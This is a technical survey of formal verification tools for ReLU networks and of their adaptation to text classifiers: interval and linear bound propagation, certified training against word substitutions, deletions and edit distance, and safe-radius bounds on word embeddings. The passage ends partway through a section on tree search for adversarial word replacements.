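# Formal verifiers for ReLU networks and text embeddings: why the tools fit poorly, and the attempts to adapt them

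## How ReLU verifiers work and how text reaches a network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in some stated set, which is usually infinite. Testing cannot do this, because a classifier that labels ten thousand test images correctly may still fail on the next one. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers, and their developers have compared them in a public competition every year since 2020. In the latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), most of the benchmarks came from image models and control systems. Researchers turned to text late, and the existing methods fit it poorly.

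In this section, a neural network is a function made of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. Researchers built the best-known verifiers for networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x). Much of the trouble with text comes from how those verifiers handle ReLUs and what kind of input they can take.

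### The query

A verification query consists of a network f, an input region C and a property P that the output must satisfy. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) write the claim to be verified as "if x ∈ C and y = f(x), then P(y)". The competition also sets a time limit for each query.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists queries that show these parts in practice. Its networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network uses the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft to score five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. In one query, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the drone, and both are travelling at 960 feet per second or more.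 For these inputs, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Every point in that input region describes a situation two aircraft could be in.

Most queries about image classifiers concern robustness: the classifier must keep an image's known label when each pixel value changes by at most ε. The region is an ε-cube, the set of all vectors whose coordinates each lie within ε of the original image's.

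Verifiers search for a counterexample to the property. Bunel and colleagues add a last layer that computes the margin by which the property holds (say, the score of the right class minus the score of a rival), then find the minimum of that margin over the region. A positive minimum proves the property, while a negative one comes with a counterexample. Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than a proof. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to make a network misread a handwritten eight, but exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network read it as a two.

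Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". Neither should ever return a false proof, but this guarantee may not hold in practice because many of the algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Rounding also affects counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues needed special rules for those that hold only to within rounding error.

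### Two cases per neuron

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged (the active case) and replaces a negative number with zero (the inactive case). It is linear in both cases. If the case of every neuron is fixed, the whole network becomes one linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds its minimum quickly. Verification is difficult because the same neuron can be active at some points of the input region and inactive at others.

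The brute-force approach is to try every combination, which means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so they could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, tries to delay splitting ReLUs into cases, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls its key idea. The solver starts with values for all the neurons that may violate some of the constraints. It repairs the linear constraints with the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, and then repairs ReLUs whose output does not match their input, which may break a linear constraint again. It splits a ReLU into its two cases and solves each separately only when that ReLU keeps needing repair.

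Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex but now uses a different default procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how this procedure adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. When it has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest effect on the total.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are forms of branch and bound. Such a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, it stops with a proof. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing a neuron to a different one of its two cases in each half, and bounds the margin on each half. It discards any part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest.

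These techniques help on average but probably cannot remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their proof builds networks that evaluate logical formulas. The inputs stand for truth values, and the output can reach a certain number only if some assignment makes the formula true. The published proof has a gap in the step meant to force each continuous input x close to 0 or 1. That step requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 also satisfies this because both terms are zero. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

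Instead of splitting, a verifier can relax the network by replacing each neuron with something simpler that is guaranteed to contain its true behaviour. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the relaxation that needs the least computation. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and pushes them through the network layer by layer. In the version that Gowal and colleagues use, each interval has a midpoint μ and a half-width r. A layer Wx + b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed, and the ReLU is then applied to both ends of the interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds can be very loose, so Gowal and colleagues trained the network to keep its worst-case bound small, which is called certified training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the share of test images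 without a robustness proof from 3.67% for the best earlier method to 2.23%, at ε = 0.1.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly keep more information by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input x runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. Substituting these lines backwards, layer by layer, leaves a linear expression in the network's inputs, whose minimum over a cube can be found with simple arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues reported computing a bound for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for activation functions with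 no straight pieces, such as the sigmoid, because lines can enclose a curve too.

IBP, CROWN and DeepPoly are incomplete on their own, but most strong tools now use such methods to compute bounds within a branch-and-bound search. Marabou runs a DeepPoly/CROWN pass at every new state of its search. αβ-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, alternates between quickly computing linear bounds on a graphics processor and splitting on individual neurons.

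### A network small enough to check by hand

A small example network has inputs x₁ and x₂, neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the score h₁ − h₂. At the point (1, 0.5), the neurons output 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1. The query is whether the score stays positive on the whole ε-cube around that point.

With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The sum lies in [1.1, 1.9] and the difference in [0.1, 0.9]. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The score is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8, so IBP has proved that it cannot be negative for any input in this range.

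With ε = 0.4, the sum lies in [0.7, 2.3] and the difference in [−0.3, 1.3], which the ReLU clips to [0, 1.3]. The interval for the score is now [−0.6, 2.3], which includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't prove the score's sign. But the score can't actually reach −0.6, because that bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.6, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.4.

Splitting on h₂ resolves this. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron is active and the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never below 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, the neuron outputs zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is above 1.2 because both inputs are at least 0.6 there. So the true minimum is 0.2 and the property holds. The split helps because keeping the formula for h₂ lets x₁ cancel. It would not help with plain intervals, since h₂ still ranges up to 1.3 in the active half.

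CROWN's lines also give a proof at ε = 0.4, and without a split, though only just. They bound h₂ from above by 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Putting that into the score gives at least 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375, whose smallest value on the cube is 0.05. Widen the cube slightly and this fails as well, and only the split still works:

| ε | Lower bound from intervals (IBP) | Lower bound from lines (CROWN) | True minimum, from splitting |
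|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

One split was enough here because only one neuron was in doubt. In a real network, a wider region leaves more neurons in doubt and makes every bound looser, so the computation needed for a proof can grow very steeply with ε.

### From text to vectors

So far, we have assumed that the input is a list of numbers. An embedding converts text into such a list, and two kinds of embedding matter here.

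A word embedding is a lookup table. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define it as a map from a finite set, such as a vocabulary, to vectors of real numbers. If each word gets d numbers, a text of m words is a point in m × d dimensions, and shorter texts are padded to m words. A query about changing the third word lets the third block of d numbers vary and holds the rest fixed.

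A sentence embedding computes one vector for a whole sentence, now usually with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) used one that outputs 384 numbers. A much smaller classifier then takes that vector as input and predicts, for example, whether a user has just asked a chatbot if it is human. The full system is the embedding E followed by the classifier N, but in this kind of work the verifier receives only N, so the proof doesn't cover how E handles a typing error or an unusual phrase.

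Even hundreds of input dimensions limit how a verifier can split a problem. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a solver can divide the input region into smaller ones. When Marabou divides a query among several processors, by default it splits the input region only if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on neurons.

The deeper problem is that most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so the embedding has no inverse on most of the space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the regions of vector space that a verifier checks and the sentences those regions are meant to represent. They also use it more loosely for any distortion that the embedding introduces, such as placing two sentences with different meanings close together.

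Images mostly do not have this problem. A slightly changed word vector usually belongs to no word, but an image with a slightly changed pixel is still an image, and nearly always of the same thing. Stored images are discrete too, because each colour value comes in 256 steps, but the steps are tiny and every combination of them is an image. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each and lets every number move up or down by a single step. The cube around one picture then holds up to 3³⁰⁷² storable images, and a person would struggle to tell any of them apart.

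Suppose the toy network scores words for praise, and its vocabulary consists of "good" at (1, 0.5), "decent" at (1.3, 0.2) and "dire" at (1.4, −0.1). The proof at ε = 0.2 covers infinitely many vectors but only one word, the starting word "good". At ε = 0.4 the cube also contains "decent", so the proof covers a word substitution. At ε = 0.55 a complete verifier reports a counterexample, the vector (1, −0.05) with a score of −0.1, but no word has that vector, and both words in the cube score above zero. At ε = 0.6 the cube reaches "dire", which correctly scores −0.2, so a positive score throughout the cube is no longer a desirable property.

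So a proof over a region of vectors holds for every text whose embedding falls inside the region, even if there are few. But a counterexample applies to text only if some text has that vector, and usually none does, so a complete verifier is complete for vectors but not for text.

A vocabulary is finite, so when only one word can change, running the network on every permitted text covers every case without a verifier. When several words can change at once, the number of texts grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words with eight permitted substitutes for each word has 9²⁰ variants, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which makes a region that encloses all of them more attractive.

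### Three mismatches

Verifiers take continuous regions as input, but texts form a discrete set, so someone has to choose a shape that contains the texts of interest and little else, with no help from the verifier. Casadio and colleagues wrote in *ANTONIO* that copying the method used for images, by drawing small balls around training sentences, yields "a mathematically sound but pragmatically useless result".

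Transformers use operations that are not piecewise linear. Self-attention combines the vectors of a text using weights it computes from those same vectors, which involves multiplying variables together and taking exponentials. These operations can't be split into a finite number of linear cases, so the exact case analysis used in the toy example doesn't work for them. A verifier can still compute upper and lower bounds on the operations and split their ranges to tighten those bounds.

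Language models are also large. In *ANTONIO*, Casadio and colleagues judged that verifiers could not handle even BERT, a small model by later standards, so they verified only the classifier on top. Size makes loose bounds looser and every split take more computation, but it does not rule out verification by itself. The competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, where some queries change a single pixel.

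Several groups have at least partly adapted these tools to text, despite the common complaint that nobody has. La Malfa and colleagues modified CNN-Cert and POPQORN, two bound-propagation tools for convolutional and recurrent networks, so that only the vectors of chosen words vary. They kept the continuous ball around those words, so most of the embedding gap remains. Casadio and colleagues leave the transformer out of the proof, which avoids both its size and the operations that verifiers handle poorly, and focus on the shape of the region. Others propagate bounds through self-attention in small transformers, but use plain ε-balls for the input. The earliest attempts, from 2019, handled the discreteness of text directly by listing permitted substitutes for each word and using IBP to cover every combination of them.

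## Bounding every allowed word substitution

Two groups applied IBP to text in September 2019. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets every word of a text change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allows only a few changes per text, which can be synonyms or typing errors. In both papers, each position in the text has a list of the original word (or character) and its permitted substitutes. Each permitted text takes one entry from each position's list, and the classifier must label every permitted text correctly.

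Checking the permitted texts one by one soon becomes impractical. Ten positions with six options each give 6¹⁰ texts, about 60 million. The film reviews in Jia and colleagues' experiments have a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

### From a word list to a proof

For each position in the text, the method looks up the vectors of the allowed words and encloses them in a region. It then propagates bounds through the network and checks whether the correct label still scores highest in the worst case. Jia and colleagues use a hyper-rectangle, a box with its own lower and upper limit in each dimension. If φ(w) is the vector of word w, the limits in dimension j are the smallest and largest values of φ(w)ⱼ among the allowed words. The box therefore contains every allowed substitute, which an ε-ball around the original word may not.

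For example, the one-word text "great" might have the vector (0.9, 0.2), with "superb" at (0.5, 0.8) and "nice" at (0.1, 0.1) as its allowed substitutes. The box around these vectors runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.8 in the second. Its corner at (0.9, 0.8) is neither one of the three word vectors nor a mixture of them, because the only mixture with 0.9 in the first dimension is "great" itself, which has 0.2 in the second. If a neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the box allows a sum of up to 1.7, although the largest sum for any of the three words is 1.3.

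The small network from the previous section, whose score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), assigns the three words scores of 0.4, 1.3 and 0.2. All are positive, so the property holds. IBP on the box puts the first neuron in [0.2, 1.7] and the second in [0, 0.8]. This gives the score a range of [−0.6, 1.7], and the check fails because the lower bound is negative. The true minimum over the whole box is 0.2, so the failure comes from IBP rather than the box. IBP again combines two extremes, here the first neuron's minimum and the second's maximum, although no single input reaches both.

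Many text classifiers also contain operations that aren't piecewise linear. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Attention layers do this too, and they use a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for both operations. To bound a product, the verifier multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, and smallest in the opposite case.

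### Simplex bounds

Huang and colleagues allow at most δ substitutions per text. Separate boxes for each position can't express that limit, because they also admit texts in which every word has changed, so the method encloses whole texts instead. For δ = 1, Huang and colleagues write the original text and every text with exactly one substitution as one long vector each, and use the set of all mixtures of these vectors, which they call a simplex.

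A linear function reaches its extremes at the corners of the shape, so the verifier can run each corner text through the first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron, without constructing the shape. For the three words above, this gives [0.2, 1.3] for x₁ + x₂, which excludes the impossible 1.7. The bounds are exact for each first-layer neuron taken separately. From the second layer on, Huang and colleagues use ordinary intervals, so the bounds can become loose again. On the small network, their method narrows the score's range to [−0.5, 1.3], which still doesn't prove that the score is positive.

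For larger δ there are too many corner texts, so Huang and colleagues multiply each single change by δ instead. With δ = 3, the step from "great" to "superb" grows from (−0.4, 0.6) to (−1.2, 1.8). The stretched shape still contains every permitted text, since a text with three changes is the average of three stretched corners. But it also contains vectors far from any word.

How much the stretched simplex helps depends on which words feed into a neuron. Suppose a text consists of "great" ten times, at most three words may change, and a neuron adds up all twenty numbers in the embeddings. Its value is 11 for the original text and ranges from 8.3 to 11.6 under the allowed substitutions. The simplex gives exactly this range, while the boxes give 2 to 17. For a neuron that adds up only the first word's two numbers, the true range is 0.2 to 1.3. The boxes give 0.2 to 1.7, and the simplex gives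 a looser −1.6 to 1.7. Simplex bounds suit properties that allow few changes, and boxes suit Jia and colleagues' property, which lets every word change.

### Training on the bound

Both groups found that IBP proves very little about an ordinarily trained network, so they used certified training. In Jia and colleagues' notation, training minimises

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the worst-case loss).

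The bound comes from giving the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. By the end of training, it has most of the weight in the loss, with κ at 0.8 for Jia and colleagues' film-review models and the equivalent figure at 0.75 for Huang and colleagues.

Jia and colleagues start with a box that contains only the original word's vector and slowly grow it to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the certified accuracy of their simplest model fell from 68.8% to 46.6% on development data. They also add a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector separately, and they draw the box around the transformed vectors. In the example, a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ would turn the three words into 1.1, 1.3 and 0.2, so the box would run from 0.2 to 1.3. This avoids the impossible corner for the same reason simplex bounds do, and it still works when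 every word changes at once. When they drew the box before this layer, or removed the layer, their convolutional network (CNN) never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data, compared with 72.5% in the standard setup.

### How much the two groups could certify

Jia and colleagues tested two tasks. In IMDB, the network labels film reviews as positive or negative. In SNLI, it decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and only the second sentence may change. Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which IBP proves that every permitted variant gets the right label. They also measured accuracy under a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them in search of an error. True robust accuracy must lie between these two figures.

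| Network and task | Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| CNN, IMDB | With random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| CNN, IMDB | Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LSTM, IMDB | With random substitutions | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Certified | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Attention model, SNLI | Ordinary | 40.3 | 1.4 |
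| Attention model, SNLI | With random substitutions | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| Attention model, SNLI | Certified | 73.7 | 72.4 |

For the certified CNN, the two figures differ by 0.8 points, so the vectors between the words and the loose intervals together lower certified accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The embedding gap nearly disappears because training adjusts both the vectors and the network to suit the boxes. This training also lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB text from 89% to 81%. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, and it reached only 86% accuracy on its training data.

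Certified training helped less on SNLI. Under attack, the model trained with random substitutions scored only 2.9 points lower than the model with certified training. The random-substitution model's certified accuracy was 1.4%, but this may mostly reflect loose bounds. Certificates are still much faster to compute than the genetic attack, which took over three hours for 1,000 reviews, while IBP took five seconds.

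Huang and colleagues could sometimes settle such doubts by checking every variant, because they allowed few changes per text. They used single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and news stories in four categories (AG News). Each typing error replaces a letter with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard, so "you've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters, has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants with one to three errors. They also tried adversarial training, which looks for a damaging variant of each example during training and adds it to the data. They used HotFlip, which picks substitutions using the network's gradients, both for this search and for the attack at test time.

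| Task and permitted changes | Training | Unaltered text (%) | Under attack (%) | Every variant checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, 3 typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, 3 typing errors | Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
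| SST, 3 synonyms | Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, 2 typing errors | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, 2 typing errors | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG News, 2 typing errors | Certified | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The results for typing errors on SST are the best argument for verification in either paper. Adversarial training scores slightly higher than certified training against the HotFlip attack, but its score drops by 49 points when every variant is checked. One variant that HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" and flipped the predicted label. The argument is much weaker for synonyms. Certified training gained 1.9 points of true robustness over adversarial training but lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 synonym variants, so checking them all was feasible anyway.

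### Moving the words closer together

The size of the region depends on where the embedding places the words. GloVe, the standard set of word vectors that both groups used, is based on which words occur near each other in text, so synonyms may not lie close together. Huang and colleagues repeated their synonym experiment with counter-fitted vectors, a version of GloVe adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The number of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for an ordinarily trained network and a single substitution. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly. The permitted synonyms came from a paraphrase database that also supplied word pairs for the counter-fitting, so this test favored the adjusted vectors.

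Taken to the extreme, this idea would give all synonyms the same vector, and every box would shrink to a point. But substitutes have substitutes of their own. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through their lists, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network that gave all these words the same vector would be perfectly robust to these substitutions but useless for judging reviews.

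*Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the embedding to avoid that collapse. Its loss, the embedding interval bound constraint (EIBC), has two parts. The first minimizes the sum, over all dimensions, of the largest distance between a word and any of its synonyms in that dimension. The second pushes the word away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart. The paper also proves that, for a fixed network, the widths of the output intervals are at most a constant times the widths of the widest input box, so smaller boxes tighten a bound on the widths of all later intervals.

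In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding EIBC to ordinary certified training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST. EIBC followed by a single pass of ordinary training reached 72.37% on IMDB, and further ordinary training made the result worse. The 76.73% comes from their own tuned version of ordinary certified training. They list Jia and colleagues' CNN at 67.83%, although the original paper gives 74.2%, so comparisons within their experiments are safer than comparisons across papers.

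### What the lists leave out

A certificate covers only the substitutions on the lists. Jia and colleagues took at most eight neighbours per word from a counter-fitted space, and at test time they used a language model to remove substitutes that made the text much less likely. Of the 50,000 words, 24,389 have no neighbours, so almost half the vocabulary can never change. A network can obtain certificates by relying on these fixed words. Jia and colleagues saw this risk for words outside the vocabulary and deleted them from the reviews, but the risk presumably remains for vocabulary words with empty lists.

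Wang and colleagues tested incomplete synonym lists by training on a random subset of each word's synonyms and certifying against all of them. Ordinary certified training lost accuracy quickly as the subset shrank, while EIBC with ordinary training lost less. The certificates still cover only the synonyms on the full lists.

The lists also contain loose synonyms. In Jia and colleagues' examples, the attack changes "worst" to "toughest", "badly written" to "desperately written", and a "really bad" film to a "really wicked" one, which some readers would take as praise. If a substitution changes the correct label, the certificate proves that the network gets the altered text wrong. Jia and colleagues based their lists on an earlier attack, and human judges found that its altered texts kept their labels. But judges can read only a sample, and the certificate assumes that the label holds for all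 10³¹ variants of a typical review.

Depth is another limit. Huang and colleagues used a single convolutional layer followed by a few small layers, and expected the bounds to loosen as networks grew deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Wang and colleagues list the same restriction for their own method.

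Finally, each substitution replaces one word with one word, so it can't change "not good" to "bad" or drop a "very". Inserting a word shifts every later word by one position, so each later box would have to contain two neighbouring words from the text, which are usually unrelated.

### Deletions and programmed edits

In *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) verified whether deleting any number of words could make a network more confident in its original answer. They were worried about networks that ignore most of their input. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, a search could delete at least 78% of the words in the first sentence without making the network less confident. Some deletions may legitimately increase confidence, such as removing "somewhat" from a claim, but they judged these to be very rare in their data.

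Welbl and colleagues verified a decomposable attention model, which compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other and has no recurrent layers. Deleting a word removes its attention weight, and the remaining weights grow so that they add up to 1 again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the last word changes the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. They computed this exactly for each single-word deletion and took the minimum and maximum of each number across those deletions. From these they derived bounds for deleting several words, and used IBP for the remaining layers.

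Certified training raised the share of SNLI examples with both a correct answer and a proof from 2.83% to 18.36%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.22% to 75.51%. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, the share rose from 7.77% to 17.44%, but accuracy fell by more than that, from 60.00% to 44.95%.

For sentences of up to 12 tokens, they could check every deletion, and the result was the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for typing errors. The adversarially trained model gave correct answers and satisfied the property on 31.90% of the examples, compared with 20.68% for the certified model. But IBP could prove this for only 5.13% of the examples with the adversarially trained model, compared with 19.29% with the certified one.

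A more general approach lets the user write a program that defines the permitted edits, including combinations of substitutions, insertions and deletions. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) describes A3T, a training method that searches for damaging examples of some edits and uses intervals to bound the others. The user chooses which edits go in each group. A3T requires a network whose first layer is linear or convolutional, which rules out recurrent networks.

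ARC, the method in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), removes that restriction by using the order in which an LSTM processes words. After each word, the LSTM represents the text so far as a single vector, the hidden state. Many edited texts share the same beginning, so ARC stores the hidden states for each beginning and reuses them. Where different edits lead to the same point in the text, ARC joins their hidden states into one region and continues from there. Because ARC has no fixed grid of positions, it can handle an inserted word without a box that mixes neighbouring words. The joined regions are still approximations, and any looseness in them carries over to every later word.

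### Certificates for edit distance

More recent work replaces the lists of allowed substitutions with a limit on the number of character edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A certificate for distance 2 covers every text within two edits of the original, including nonsense. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that networks receive sequences of vectors, so verification requires a related measure, the ERP distance, which compares those sequences directly.

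*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that calculates how far one edit can move the output of a convolutional classifier. This number is called the Lipschitz constant, and calculating it doesn't require regions or propagated intervals. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the effect of an edit on the whole network at 1 or less. A single run is then enough to produce the certificate. If one edit can change the lead of the winning class by at most 1, a lead of 2.5 survives any two edits.

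On AG News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of test examples against any single character edit (Levenshtein distance 1) and 13.93% against any two, and it ran about 10,000 times faster than existing methods. Huang and colleagues' network withstood two typing errors on 87.1% of the same dataset, but that property covers far fewer variants of each text. A text of 300 letters has at most 300 variants with one of their keyboard errors, compared with about 15,000 at Levenshtein distance 1 with a 26-letter alphabet.

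Randomised smoothing can also certify robustness within an edit distance, by classifying many copies of a text with words randomly deleted and taking a vote. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves such a guarantee for the voting classifier, and the case in which every edit is a substitution sets the radius. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the share of deleted words to the length of the text and obtains stronger certificates than CERT-ED, especially for long texts.

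## CNN-Cert and POPQORN applied to word embeddings

For their proofs, La Malfa and colleagues drew a ball around the vectors of a text, as image verifiers do around an image, and measured how large it could get before the network's answer might change. This approach, unlike the methods in the previous section, does not start from a rule about which edits to allow. They used CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent networks.

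### Bracketing the safe radius

The maximal safe radius of a text is the largest ε for which every vector within distance ε of the text's embedding gets the same class as the text. The user chooses which words may change, and the other words keep their vectors. The radius depends only on whether the class stays the same, so a misclassified text has a safe radius too.

Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues bound it from above and below. Any radius that a verifier proves safe is a lower bound. If the model classifies an altered text differently, the distance from the original to that text is an upper bound.

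In the toy network from the first section, the starting word is "good" at (1, 0.5), and distance means the largest change in any coordinate. CROWN's lines prove that the score stays positive up to a radius of about 0.417. The true safe radius is 0.5, because the vector (1, 0) scores exactly zero. No word has that vector, and the nearest word with a negative score is "dire", at a distance of 0.6. If the true radius were unknown, the proof would still give a lower bound of about 0.417, and "dire" would give an upper bound of 0.6.

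No two words in this vocabulary are more than 0.6 apart. If a verifier could certify a radius larger than 0.6, the ball would contain the whole vocabulary, and no replacement for "good" could change the answer. La Malfa and colleagues call this largest distance the diameter. They rescale every dimension of an embedding to run from 0 to 1, and for d dimensions they use √d as the diameter, the straight-line distance between opposite corners of the cube. Real words rarely lie at opposite corners, so requiring a radius above √d is stricter than necessary.

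### One change to two tools

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends CROWN to convolutional networks. It produces the same kind of linear bound in the inputs but keeps the bound in the form of a convolution, which takes much less computation than a single large weight matrix. The minimum of a linear function over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the norm of its coefficients. CNN-Cert searches for the largest provable radius by bisection, trying a larger ε after each proof and a smaller one after each failure.

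Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert only on images, and the radii it certified were often far too small. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex could compute the exact safe radius, which averaged 0.0830, while CNN-Cert certified 0.0371. The exact radius could not be computed for larger networks. On a seven-layer network, CNN-Cert certified 0.0079 and the smallest successful attack changed the input by 0.1902, so the true radius could be anywhere in between.

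Lines are not enough to bound recurrent networks, because the graph of each product inside an LSTM is a curved surface over two variables. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) encloses each surface between two planes found by gradient descent. The bounds are then all linear, so the tool can substitute backwards from the last word to the first. This takes a lot of computation. With 16 graphics processors, bounding 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs that read four steps and a day for those that read fourteen.

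To use these tools on text, La Malfa and colleagues held the coordinates of the unchanged words fixed and propagated intervals only for the others. They cut AG News stories to 49 words and represented each word with 50 numbers, so a story has 2,450 coordinates, of which 50 can vary in a query about one word. Ko and colleagues had already done this on a small scale. They certified a radius for each word of a question in a classifier that predicts the type of answer expected. The word "name" had one of the three smallest radii in a question about an entity, as did "mountain" in a question about a location.

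### A tree search over real words

For the upper bound, La Malfa and colleagues looked for real words that change the predicted class. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which samples moves at random and spends more effort on branches that have gone well. Here a move picks a word to change. The first level of the tree has one branch per word of the text, and each further level changes one more word. On each branch, the search samples replacements from the original word's nearest neighbours (up to 1,000 or 10,000 of them), runs the network, and records the largest drop in its confidence. Averaging the drops worked slightly worse, since one damaging replacement can disappear among many harmless ones. The search next expands the branch with the highest value of

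Q/N + 0.5 √(2 ln N′ / N),

where Q measures the confidence lost on that branch, N counts the visits to it and N′ counts the visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have already done damage, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

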